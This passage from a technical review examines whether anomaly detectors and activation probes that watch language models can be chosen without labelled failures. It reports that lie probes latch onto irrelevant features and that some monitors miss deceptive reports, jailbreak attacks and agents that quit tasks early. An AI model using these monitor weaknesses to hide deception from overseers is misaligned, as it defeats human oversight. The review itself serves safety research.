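A case has a high $a_j$ when candidates with high trust values $h_i$ rank it near the top, and a candidate has a high $h_i$ when it ranks cases with high $a_j$ near the top. The ensemble method also alternates, in its case between choosing candidates and computing an answer. It first averages all the rankings to get a provisional answer, then builds a group from the candidates that correlate best with that answer and recomputes the answer from the group. Each candidate's internal score is its correlation with the final answer.

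All of these methods fail if most of the pool makes the same mistake. For example, suppose a pool has six detectors that respond to long answers and four that respond to deception, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0 between the groups. ModelCentrality gives each length detector $5 \times 0.9 / 9 = 0.5$ and each deception detector $3 \times 0.9 / 9 = 0.3$, so it picks a length detector. HITS would also favor the length detectors, giving them more weight over its iterations. A builder can cause this problem accidentally by including many variants of one detector.

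### The test on 39 datasets

Ma and colleagues built a pool of 297 candidate detectors from eight algorithms with many hyperparameter settings, and tested every internal score on 39 public datasets. Their main measure was average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ordering of the cases has an average precision close to the share of anomalies, which is 13% on average in these datasets, so the baseline is about 0.13, not 0.5.

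The fixed choice was isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a case as anomalous if it ends up alone after few splits. Ma and colleagues averaged its results over all 81 settings in the pool to represent a user who picks settings blindly. For ModelCentrality and UDR, the table gives the versions that compare rankings with a measure that gives more weight to the top ranks.

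| How the detector was chosen | Mean average precision | p-value for beating random choice | Comparable to the candidate ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie–Beni index | 0.354 | 0.500 | 127th |
| Excess mass | 0.322 | 0.539 | 115th |
| IREOS | 0.335 | 0.303 | 99th |
| UDR | 0.384 | 0.004 | 93rd |
| ModelCentrality | 0.404 | below 0.001 | 82nd |
| HITS | 0.397 | below 0.001 | 95th |
| Ensemble | 0.371 | 0.002 | 81st |
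| Random choice | 0.342 | – | 144th |
| Isolation forest, random settings | 0.399 | – | 84th |

None of the stand-alone scores did significantly better than random choice. The cluster measures failed even though Ma and colleagues computed them using the true number of anomalies, which a builder wouldn't know. The agreement scores beat random choice, but none significantly beat isolation forest, and they require the builder to fit every model in the pool first. IREOS was the slowest score to compute, taking more than 16 days on a dataset of 49,534 cases.

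The last column shows how much each method could still improve. For each method, Ma and colleagues found the smallest $q$ at which the $q$-th best candidate on each dataset was no longer significantly better than the method's pick. For isolation forest, $q$ was 84, so dozens of candidates on a typical dataset were better. This measure is lenient, because a test on 39 datasets can miss real differences. Other algorithms had a higher average precision than isolation forest on 28 of the 39 datasets. However, the best algorithm varied from dataset to dataset, and the internal scores did not reliably identify it.

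The result for random choice also depends on which detectors are in the pool. The 36 one-class support-vector machines, which draw a boundary around the normal data, averaged only 0.246. Removing them would raise random choice to about 0.355, as high as the best stand-alone score. Isolation forests make up 27% of the pool and are the best algorithm in it on average. They may have shifted the consensus towards their own output, which would help explain why the agreement scores did about as well as isolation forest and no better.

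The version published in 2023, *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* by Ma, Zhao and colleagues, reports the same figures for average precision. The AUROC results in its appendix are a little less uniform. IREOS beat random choice (0.730 against 0.704, p = 0.006), and some versions of ModelCentrality beat isolation forest by statistically significant margins of less than 0.01. The abstract describes isolation forest as having its default settings, but the experiments still use the average over 81 settings.

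Isolation forest works well as the fixed detector because many people have already tested it on labelled anomalies, so this choice depends on labels too. Ma and colleagues call it the strongest baseline because it had the best average in their own results, which they needed labels to calculate. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, a comparison in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, cites a study of six algorithms on 16 datasets in which isolation forest also came first.

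### Tests on other kinds of data

Liu, Lee and Paparrizos (2025), in *TSB-AutoAD*, ran a similar test on time series from nine domains, including medicine, finance and web services. They evaluated 70 variants of 20 automated methods, which included excess mass and mass-volume, cluster measures, ModelCentrality, HITS and methods that learn from labelled data. More than half of the variants failed to beat choosing a detector at random, and 75% did worse than using the single best detector on every series. Only 10% beat the ordinary practice of labelling some series in each domain and using whichever detector did best on them.

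Random choice was a stronger baseline here than in Ma and colleagues' test, because Liu and colleagues first tuned each algorithm on labelled training series and kept only its best settings, so even a random pick was well tuned. They also used the evaluation labels to select the single best detector, which gave it an advantage no builder would have. The result is still discouraging for internal scores, and it comes from a different research group and a different kind of data. Averaging the scores of all the candidates proved robust, but it requires running every one of them.

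Benign data alone can sometimes help in choosing a detector. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) compares 208 systems that detect faulty machines by sound. Choosing a system by the variance of its scores on normal sounds beat random choice by 2.4 percentage points, but was 1.2 points worse than a fixed choice made with labels. Variance may be informative here because all of these systems score a sound by its distance to its nearest neighbours. If the detectors' scores had unrelated scales, rescaling could change the variance arbitrarily.

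Idan (2024), in *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models*, is more optimistic about agreement among detectors. Her method looks for a group of detectors that agree on the strongest outliers but disagree on the exact order of ordinary cases, on the theory that such detectors make independent errors. She reports that, on ten datasets, comparing a detector with this group evaluates it about as well as labels do. But the labels helped shape the method. Her first version did poorly on datasets where someone had merged ordinary classes to create "anomalies", so she changed the definition of an ordinary case. A builder with no labelled failures would not have noticed the problem.

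### Learning from past datasets

If a fixed choice works because of past labels, a builder could use those labels more systematically. *Automating Outlier Detection via Meta-Learning* (2020) introduced a method for this called MetaOD, and *Automatic Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* presents its later form. MetaOD starts with a table of how well 302 candidates performed on earlier, labelled datasets. It describes each dataset by summary statistics and learns how these relate to the candidates' performance. It can then predict which candidate will do best on a new dataset from that dataset's summary statistics alone.

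*Toward Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and Akoglu, 2022) identifies a weakness in matching datasets by their statistics. Most cases in a dataset are normal, so the statistics mainly describe normal cases. Two datasets can therefore have similar statistics but contain different anomalies that call for different detectors. The paper's method, ELECT, treats two datasets as similar if the same candidate detectors do well on both. The new dataset has no labels, so ELECT estimates this similarity with a model trained on the old datasets. The model predicts the difference in performance between two candidates from their internal scores, including ModelCentrality and HITS. ELECT fits a few candidates on the new data, finds the old datasets on which they seem to rank in the same order, and chooses the candidate that did best on those datasets. It then repeats the search with more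 candidates to refine the match.

Zhao and colleagues, from the same university as Ma and colleagues, report that ELECT significantly outperformed MetaOD on a testbed built to contain related datasets. This suggests that internal scores carry some information, even though each is too weak to use alone. But learning how to combine them requires labelled anomalies.

Tests by other researchers give mixed support to learning from past datasets. *MSAD* (2025) trains a selector to recognise which detectors suit a given time series, so that the user need not run them all. Sylligardos (2025), in *Fast or Accurate?*, reports that such selectors consistently outperform individual detectors. Liu and colleagues included both MetaOD and MSAD in their benchmark and found that methods relying on historical data lost accuracy on series unlike their training data. These findings are compatible if the methods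 work as long as new anomalies resemble old ones. For a deception probe, the old datasets would be instructed lies, role-play and other staged failures, so the builder would have to assume, as with stand-in labels, that real failures resemble staged ones.

### Comparing normal data with random noise

Dai and Fan (2025), in *AUTOUAD*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, avoid past labels altogether. They set aside some of the normal data for validation and generate an equal number of artificial cases from a Gaussian distribution. Each feature of the artificial cases has the same mean and variance as in the training data, but the features are independent of one another. The method then measures how far apart a detector scores the two sets. With $\bar{s}$ for a mean score and $V$ for a variance, the normalised pseudo discrepancy (NPD) is

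$$\text{NPD} = \frac{(\bar{s}_{\text{gen}} - \bar{s}_{\text{val}})^2}{2(V_{\text{gen}} + V_{\text{val}}) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An automated search tries different hyperparameters and keeps those with the highest NPD.

The method assumes that a detector good at spotting broken correlations will also be good at spotting real anomalies. For example, if long tasks normally produce long reports, the artificial Gaussian cases will include long tasks with one-line reports, and detectors that flag these will get a higher NPD. Flagging a false report of normal length does not raise a detector's NPD. Another weakness is that the formula uses a square, so a detector that scores the artificial cases far below the normal ones gets as high an NPD as one that scores them far above.

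Dai and Fan tested NPD on 38 tabular datasets with four kinds of detector, fitted only to normal cases. The table shows mean AUROCs in percent. The last column shows the results when the search used the true labels.

| Detector | Random settings | Default settings | Settings chosen by NPD | Best settings, chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support-vector machine | 74.7 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
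| Autoencoder | 81.9 | 81.5 | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.5 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 80.2 |
| DPAD | 71.2 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 83.4 |

An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each case, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly. Deep SVDD and DPAD also use neural networks. NPD closed most of the gap between random and the best settings for the support-vector machine and DPAD, but none of it for Deep SVDD. For the autoencoder, excess mass and mass-volume did almost as well, at 83.1.

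In another test, the methods chose from a pool of up to 2,667 candidates of different kinds. NPD's choices averaged 83.5, compared with 78.1 for isolation forest with default settings and 75.2 for random choice. Ma and colleagues had looked for such an improvement over a fixed detector and not found one. ModelCentrality averaged 70.7 and HITS 73.4, both below random choice, which Dai and Fan attribute to most of the candidates being weak. Agreement scores had beaten random choice in Ma and colleagues' test, so their value depends heavily on the pool.

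NPD is the most promising of these methods for a builder who has only benign data. But the evidence for it comes from its inventors, and Liu and colleagues' benchmark did not include it. It also failed with Deep SVDD, and a builder without labels couldn't tell whether a new detector would behave like Deep SVDD or like the support-vector machine.

### Counting excess alarms

Particle physicists face a version of the problem when they search collision data for particles that no theory has described in advance. They have a large unlabelled sample that may contain a few interesting events, and a background template, a second sample that should contain only ordinary events. Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues (2025), in *How to pick the best anomaly detector?*, propose choosing the detector by a quantity they call ARGOS. If the detector flags a share $r$ of the unlabelled sample, and its false-positive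 rate on the template is FPR, then

$$\text{ARGOS} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\text{FPR}}} - \sqrt{\text{FPR}}.$$

To see why this works, let $\pi$ be the unknown share of interesting events. If the template is accurate, then $r = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}$. Substituting this gives

$$\text{ARGOS} = \pi\,\frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{\sqrt{\text{FPR}}}.$$

The factor $\pi$ is the same for every detector, so it does not affect their ranking. At a fixed FPR, the builder should choose the detector that raises the most alarms on the unlabelled sample, because any excess over the benign rate must come from failures. This is consistent with the proofs that benign data cannot identify the best detector, because the unlabelled sample also contains failures.

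Hein and colleagues tested ARGOS on a simulated search with about 120,000 background events in the region of interest and up to several hundred injected signal events. Their detectors were classifiers trained to tell the unlabelled sample from the template. People usually tune such classifiers by cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions on held-out data. Because almost all events are background, this average mostly reflects whether the classifier has fitted meaningless differences between the two samples, whereas ARGOS mostly reflects the events with the highest scores. Selecting by ARGOS gave better training stages, hyperparameters and architectures than selecting by loss, most clearly when signal was scarce. With the least accurate of three templates, detectors selected by loss needed 900 injected events to improve sensitivity tenfold, while those selected by ARGOS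 needed about 600.

An inaccurate template can distort ARGOS, because a detector can also raise excess alarms by spotting differences between the template and ordinary events. Hein and colleagues warn that when ARGOS is used to compare different sets of features, it will favour those the template reproduces badly. Choosing a layer for a probe also means choosing a set of features, so if the benign calibration set comes from last month's traffic, ARGOS could select the layer that best detects a change of topic.

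Detectors are also harder to compare by how many cases they flag when failures are rare. Take the two layers imagined earlier, which catch 75% and 3% of failures at an FPR of 1%. If 1% of traffic were failures, they would flag about 174 and 102 of every 10,000 cases, an easy difference to see. With 10 failures in a million requests, they would flag about 10,007 and 10,000, while chance alone moves each count by about 100. A threshold at Axelsson's rate would help. At a million requests a day, the better layer would then catch about one lie a day alongside 10 false alarms. That excess would still take about 90 days to reach three standard deviations, and the benign alarm rate would have to stay steady to well within 10% throughout.

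*AUCp*, a criterion for choosing abnormality detectors on unlabelled validation data, has a similar limit. *AUCp* (2026) reports that the criterion generally selects better models than FID, a standard measure of generated-image quality, but is reliable only when the test data contains enough abnormal cases. These criteria therefore suit common, unlabelled failures, such as unfinished tasks nobody has had time to review, better than they suit rare deception.

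### How far the results apply to language models

The anomalies in these benchmarks are mostly unlike the failures that safety detectors are meant to catch. Many of the datasets were built for ordinary classification and adapted by labelling one class, such as a digit or a diagnosis, as anomalous. Anomalies make up between 0.2% and 46% of the cases in Ma and colleagues' datasets, so even the rarest are about 200 times as common as the 10 lies in a million requests. The anomalous digits also weren't disguised as normal ones, whereas a deceptive report succeeds by looking honest. Scores that reward separability or low density would probably do worse on deception than they did in these benchmarks.

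Ma and colleagues' pool contains eight algorithms that work on different principles, so agreement between them is some evidence that they have found something real. A builder choosing a layer instead compares many versions of one probe on one model. Because neighbouring layers compute similar things, their probes would rank runs similarly whether or not they detected deception. An agreement score might favour the middle layers just because they have close neighbours on both sides.

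NPD would need changes too. The activations at one layer form a vector with thousands of strongly correlated entries, so Gaussian noise without those correlations is very different from anything the model produces. A detector could probably distinguish real activations from such noise at every layer, so the comparison would not help much in finding which layer separates lies from honest reports.

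The negative results apply more broadly than the positive ones. If an internal score cannot reliably choose among standard detectors on fairly obvious anomalies, there is little reason to trust it with subtle ones in a language model. Success on tabular data or simulated collisions shows that a method can work when its assumption about anomalies holds, but deception may violate that assumption. Builders of probes also have no equivalent of isolation forest, a default detector that has performed well on many labelled datasets. A default layer for deception probes would need a similar record on real deception, and builders lack the labels to establish one.

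## Experiments with language-model detectors fitted without failure labels

Several research groups have fitted detectors to language models' activations without labelled failures, but some used labels to choose a layer, a cluster count or another setting. A result they describe as label-free can therefore be better than a builder with no labels could achieve.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in 2022 as a way to find out what a language model internally treats as true. A monitor could then compare that with what the model tells its users. CCS takes yes-or-no questions and writes each one twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). It reads the model's activations for both versions at one layer. It then rescales all the "Yes" activations to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and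 does the same separately for the "No" activations, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. Finally, it fits a probe $p$, whose output lies between 0 and 1, by minimising the sum over all pairs of

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, penalises a probe that gives both versions 0.5. For example, a pair with outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 has a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a pair with outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 has a total loss of 0.25.

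The fitted probe depends on its random starting weights, so people usually train it several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. This makes the loss an internal score, like those in the anomaly detection benchmarks. A builder could also use it to choose between layers.

However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can have a low loss without tracking truth. Let $h$ be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for others, such as whether the question has an even number of words. Suppose a probe outputs $h$ for the "Yes" version and $1-h$ for the "No" version. Its two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both losses are zero, the lowest possible value. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that given any probe and any pattern of answers, some other probe has exactly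 the same loss and gives those answers.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, including one on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. On ordinary prompts, CCS predicted well whether a review was positive. When they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy at predicting sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their starting weights, identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two standard unsupervised methods, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, also detected the word rather than the sentiment.

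Probes can also pick up opinions stated in the prompt. When each prompt said that a character, Alice, thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. In a subtler version on another dataset, every prompt described Alice's position in the same general terms, and almost half the CCS runs still learned her opinion on the texts it applied to. Users often state their opinions in real conversations, so a lie detector built this way might track what the user believes.

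Keeping the run with the lowest loss may make this worse. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the loss favours whatever varies most. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activations of a pair's two versions, projected onto some direction. The rescaling gives both a mean of zero, so

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY].$$

The first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which lets a probe be confident. The last term raises the total when the projections have opposite signs, which lets the probe be consistent. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have a low loss, whatever it represents. If a truth probe had an average loss of 0.05 and a "Banana" probe had 0.01, the lowest-loss rule would select the "Banana" probe.

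The added word matters even though it is the same in both versions of a pair and should cancel out. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this is because models also represent combinations of features, such as "ends in Banana and says positive", which do differ between the versions. Their fix, cluster normalisation, averages the two activations of each pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and rescales each group separately. If the "Banana" pairs form one group and the "Shed" pairs another, this removes the part of the difference that depends on the word. It should preserve the information about which version is true, because averaging cancels that information out, so the grouping does not depend on it.

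The repair raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77, and that of a PCA-based method from 0.51 to 0.81, when random words were added to Mistral 7B's prompts. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the repair does not separate what a model knows from what it simulates a character as knowing. They also could not reproduce the subtler Alice experiment on three other models, where CCS did well with or without the repair. How easily irrelevant features mislead a probe therefore seems to depend on the model, and a builder without labels would not know whether their model had this problem.

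This work also used labels in two less obvious ways. Laurito and colleagues read layer 24 because their preliminary probes had been more accurate between 50% and 90% of the model's depth, and they needed labels to measure that accuracy. CCS doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because swapping true and false hardly changes the loss. Researchers normally choose the orientation that is right more than half the time, which takes only one bit of information from the labels. But a monitor with the wrong orientation would flag honest answers and pass lies.

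### Anomaly detectors on "quirky" models

Other detectors look for unusual activations without trying to find truth. The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance from the average benign case,

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the benign activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean on an ordinary ruler, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the second point breaks the correlation. Builders usually add a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ so that they can invert it. That constant and the layer are the main hyperparameters.

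EleutherAI tested such detectors on "quirky" models. It trained language models to answer questions as well as they could when the prompt mentioned Alice, and by an unreliable rule when the prompt mentioned Bob. The detector is fitted only on Alice's cases and must recognise when the model is answering in Bob's way. In the original version of the test, the detector could do this by checking for the name, and a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95.

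Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder by using 16 names like Alice and 16 like Bob. They fitted detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with names not used in fitting. They tried many kinds of detector on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and none worked across all models and tasks. For five of their ten tasks, the table gives the average AUROC across detectors and the AUROC of the best detector.

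| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

Even the best detectors, which a builder could identify only with labels, did little better than chance on three of Llama's tasks. On two of them, hemispheres and science questions, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was little to detect. On the third, city populations, Llama had learned to do this, but the detectors still failed. A builder with only benign data could not tell whether a model had no hidden behaviour or the detector was missing it.

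A change in the benign data may also have interfered with detection on the science questions. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Detectors fitted on the easy questions may therefore have treated any "false" answer as an anomaly, regardless of whom the prompt mentioned.

In an earlier report on these experiments, EleutherAI noted that high accuracy on some datasets "depends on hyperparameters that may be difficult to tune". One of these is the choice of layer, which Johnston and colleagues partly avoided by combining the scores from all layers. One of their detectors used the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are. On Mistral's addition task, its AUROC was 0.855 at the average layer and 0.999 with the layers combined. On Mistral's hemisphere task, combining layers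 raised the AUROC from 0.732 to 0.846, which was better than any single layer. Combining layers needs no labels, but it can't help when no layer has a usable signal. On Llama's hemisphere task, the AUROC stayed at 0.583.

Access to the unlabelled test cases helped more. The quantum entropy method looks for directions in which the test cases vary more than the trusted ones. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, while the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 and 0.741. Like ARGOS in particle physics, it uses the failures hidden in unlabelled data. EleutherAI suggests that this may have been easier because Bob follows a single strategy, so the test data contain many examples of the same anomaly. Failures that were each of a new kind might not share a direction that the method could find.

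Johnston and colleagues also found that datasets that were easy for one detector were usually easy for the others. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, and at 0.99 with that of a detector that used quite different features. They conclude that detectors based on activations mostly draw the same distinctions. If so, agreement scores such as ModelCentrality would be little evidence of whether any of them has found the failure.

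### Sparse features across six models

The quirks in these models were artificial. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* tests anomaly detectors on about 314,000 unsafe cases of three kinds: requests for harmful content, hateful text, and attacks written to get around a model's safety training. For each of six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters, the detectors are trained on 80% of about 206,000 safe cases.

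The method first passes each activation through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites it as 16,384 features, of which only a small fraction are active for any one input. It then groups the safe cases into clusters with similar features. The simpler of its two detectors keeps the set $M$ of the $k$ features that are active most often on safe data. It assigns a new case with features $z$ to the nearest cluster centre, $\mu_c$, and gives it the score

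$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} |z_j(x) - \mu_{c,j}|.$$

The second detector learns a separate set of features for each cluster and scores a case by how poorly those features reconstruct its activation. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC and then the TPR at 5% FPR, both averaged over the three kinds of unsafe case. The last column is for a probe trained on labelled unsafe cases.

| Model | Most frequent features | Learned features | Mahalanobis distance | Probe trained with labels |
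|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914; 67.5% | 0.896; 68.5% | 0.892; 45.8% | 0.993; 96.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937; 45.7% | 0.912; 45.0% | 0.913; 40.9% | 0.972; 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915; 42.9% | 0.917; 58.1% | 0.914; 45.8% | 0.993; 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900; 53.5% | 0.919; 71.9% | 0.843; 42.1% | 0.990; 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856; 26.4% | 0.904; 64.2% | 0.901; 64.1% | 0.983; 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762; 28.7% | 0.794; 35.9% | 0.756; 26.4% | 0.982; 87.6% |

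The AUROCs are fairly high on the five larger models, but the detectors miss many unsafe cases even at an FPR of 5%. A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a higher TPR. The first detector has its highest AUROC on LLaMA3 but catches only 45.7% of unsafe cases there, compared with 67.5% on Ministral. A one-class support-vector machine on Ministral caught 69.4%, more than any other detector fitted without labels, but its AUROC was only 0.829, so a builder choosing by AUROC would have rejected it.

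The averages also hide an uneven result because they weight the three kinds of unsafe case equally. In the paper's pooled results, the first detector catches 5.1% of all unsafe cases on Ministral and almost none on Qwen3, at a threshold that flags 5% of safe cases. This is probably because it misses nearly every case in one very large category.

A second experiment adds 53,877 benign cases from two sources absent from the training data, one of common-sense sentence completions and one of ordinary requests for help. They outnumber the roughly 41,000 familiar safe cases set aside for testing. The first detector's AUROC falls to between 0.265 and 0.750. On three of the six models it is below 0.5, so an unsafe case usually gets a lower score than a benign one. Pooling the unsafe cases may account for part of the drop, but the unfamiliar cases clearly contribute, since the detector flags between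 62% and 92% of them on four models. The detector responds to unfamiliarity, and a benign case from a new source can be further from the training data than a hateful remark.

The paper repairs the detector with labels for 1% of the unsafe cases and 1% of the new benign ones. In each cluster $c$, it replaces the score $s$ with $a_c s + b_c$ and fits the two coefficients by logistic regression. A single pair of coefficients for all clusters would not change the ranking if $a$ were positive, but separate pairs can move a whole cluster up or down. This works because unsafe and new benign cases gather in different clusters. Each model has 50 to 200 clusters, and half the unsafe cases fall into 2 to 9 of them, while half the new benign cases fall into 1 to 3 others. After the repair, the AUROCs of the two detectors range from 0.962 to 0.990 across the six models.

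One per cent comes to about 3,100 confirmed unsafe cases, far more than anyone has for spontaneous deception. With roughly ten labelled cases of each kind, the first detector scores between 0.730 and 0.892. The labelled benign cases also come from the same two sources as the benign cases in the test. A third unfamiliar source might bring the problem back, and the builder would then need labels for that source too.

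### How the sparse detectors got their settings

The paper fits its detectors without unsafe labels but uses them to choose hyperparameters. Its appendix on hyperparameters says that "selection is performed by AUROC", which requires labelled unsafe cases, so the paper's claim to use no unsafe labels "at any point" is true only of the fitting. The paper mentions no separate validation set. For the first detector, the number of clusters (50, 100 or 200) and the number of features kept (from 25 to 400) were selected separately for each model.

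These choices matter a great deal. The next table shows the first detector's AUROC with 100 clusters and different numbers of features.

| Model | 50 features | 200 features | 1,600 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.667 | 0.768 | 0.858 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.701 | 0.929 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.378 | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.875 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.820 | 0.549 | 0.701 |
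| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.759 |

With 50 features, the detector does worse than guessing on Qwen3 but is at its best on GPT-oss and Gemma. The number of clusters can matter as much. On Ministral, the AUROC is 0.914 with 50 clusters but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100, and the paper doesn't explain why. The learned-features detector has an optional second training stage that improves it on four models. On GPT-oss, this stage lowers the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.818, so the paper omits it for that model. The paper also omits it for Qwen2 1.5B. A builder with only safe data would have had no reason to treat these two models differently from the others.

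The paper chose its layers without labels, using a rule of thumb that favours layers in the middle to late part of the model. It later tested this rule on three models, counting only the attacks as failures. The chosen layer was the best one tested on LLaMA3 and GPT-oss, but on Gemma it had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.963 for layer 12. The other settings stayed at values selected for the chosen layer, which gives that layer an advantage and makes even the successes less reassuring. On LLaMA3, moving from layer 25 to layer 24 lowers the AUROC from 0.956 to 0.799, and some of that drop may come from settings that don't suit layer 24.

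### A monitor for agents that stop early

Naagarajan and Streif were more careful to keep labels out of their monitor for agents that stop early. They tested it on SILENT-Bench, which they built from simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A run counts as successful if the company's database ends in the right state, whatever the agent told the customer. The main test set has 660 runs, of which 64 succeeded.

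The monitor reads the activation $h_t$ just before the agent's step $t$ and computes

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each activation over successful runs, and $d$ is the number of activations. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations, divided by $\sqrt{d}$.

The monitor scores each run by its highest $z_t$, and this score had an AUROC of 0.787 (95% confidence interval 0.708 to 0.857). Counting the steps in a run gave 0.716, and measuring how far the transcript's text was from that of successful runs gave 0.551. Asking a language model to judge the transcript gave 0.433, no better than guessing. Some of the monitor's success comes from run length, and correcting for this lowers its AUROC to 0.679. On a separate set of runs in which no tool had returned an error,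 the monitor's AUROC was 0.624.

Whether activations or text worked better depended on which model played the customer. With GPT-4o as the customer, text had an AUROC of 0.805 and activations had 0.781. With an open model and otherwise the same procedure, text fell to 0.547 and activations rose to 0.810. Two builders who used different models to simulate the customer could therefore have chosen different signals, even if every failure had been labelled.

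Naagarajan and Streif also tested whether labels would improve the way the monitor combines its three signals (activations, text and tool errors). On an earlier set of 165 runs, weights tuned with labels gave an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.859 for equal weights. The difference is smaller than the variation between repeats of the tuning. However, the text signal alone gave 0.857 on these runs, so no weighting could add much. All these figures are somewhat high because the successful runs helped to define the average that the monitor compared them with. When Naagarajan and Streif held each successful run out of that average, equal weights gave 0.813. The comparison suggests that a builder can safely leave the weights equal, but it does not cover the choice of layer or the rule for combining steps.

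Fitting the monitor also requires knowing which runs succeeded. On SILENT-Bench, the database check that identifies the 64 successes also identifies the 596 failures. A real company might confirm some successes, for instance when a customer receives the right ticket, and know nothing about the remaining runs. The monitor seems to tolerate failures mislabelled as successes. When failures made up 30% of the runs labelled successful, its AUROC on the earlier set stayed at about 0.85, while the text signal's fell from 0.857 to 0.753.

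### How labels enter a "label-free" result

Naagarajan and Streif call a monitor label-free if no computation up to and including setting the threshold uses a failure label. They prove that tuning weights to maximise AUROC breaks this condition. Choosing a layer by AUROC also breaks it, because that is equivalent to giving one layer a weight of 1 and the others 0. Their monitor reads the final layer, which had the highest AUROC in a sweep over layers on the 165 earlier runs. They present the sweep as evidence that the choice of layer is not arbitrary. To the extent that the sweep guided the choice, they used labelled failures to build the monitor, even though they used none to fit it or set its threshold.

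Choosing settings with labels can make a result misleading in two ways. The first is that the chosen setting may have scored best by luck. With 21 successes and 144 failures, as in the sweep, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.07, and the best of eight independent guessing detectors would have an AUROC of about 0.60 on average. The inflation would be smaller in practice because layers of one model resemble each other. Testing on new runs removes it, and the figure of 0.787 comes from new runs. The sparse-feature detectors were tested on so many cases that luck can hardly have affected their AUROCs.

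The second problem remains however many new cases there are, because a builder without labelled failures can't repeat the choice. Fixing the settings before anyone looks at the labels gives a fairer estimate of how well that builder's detector would perform. Naagarajan and Streif did this for the rule that scores a run by its most unusual step. The rule was best, or tied for best, on only 3 of 13 datasets. On one set of arithmetic problems, it gave an AUROC of 0.631, while scoring by the last step would have given 0.669. They still kept the original rule because, they argued, choosing another after seeing the results would not be a clean measurement.

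The published sweeps allow a similar estimate for the frequent-features detector. A builder with labelled failures for five of the six models could use them to choose the number of features for the sixth, with 100 clusters throughout. Whichever model is left out, 1,600 features is best on average for the other five. On four of the left-out models, no other number of features gives a higher AUROC. On GPT-oss, 1,600 features gives 0.748, compared with a best of 0.875, and on Gemma it gives 0.701, compared with a best of 0.820. The average over all six models is 0.820, compared with 0.881 for the settings that *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* selected for each model using labels.

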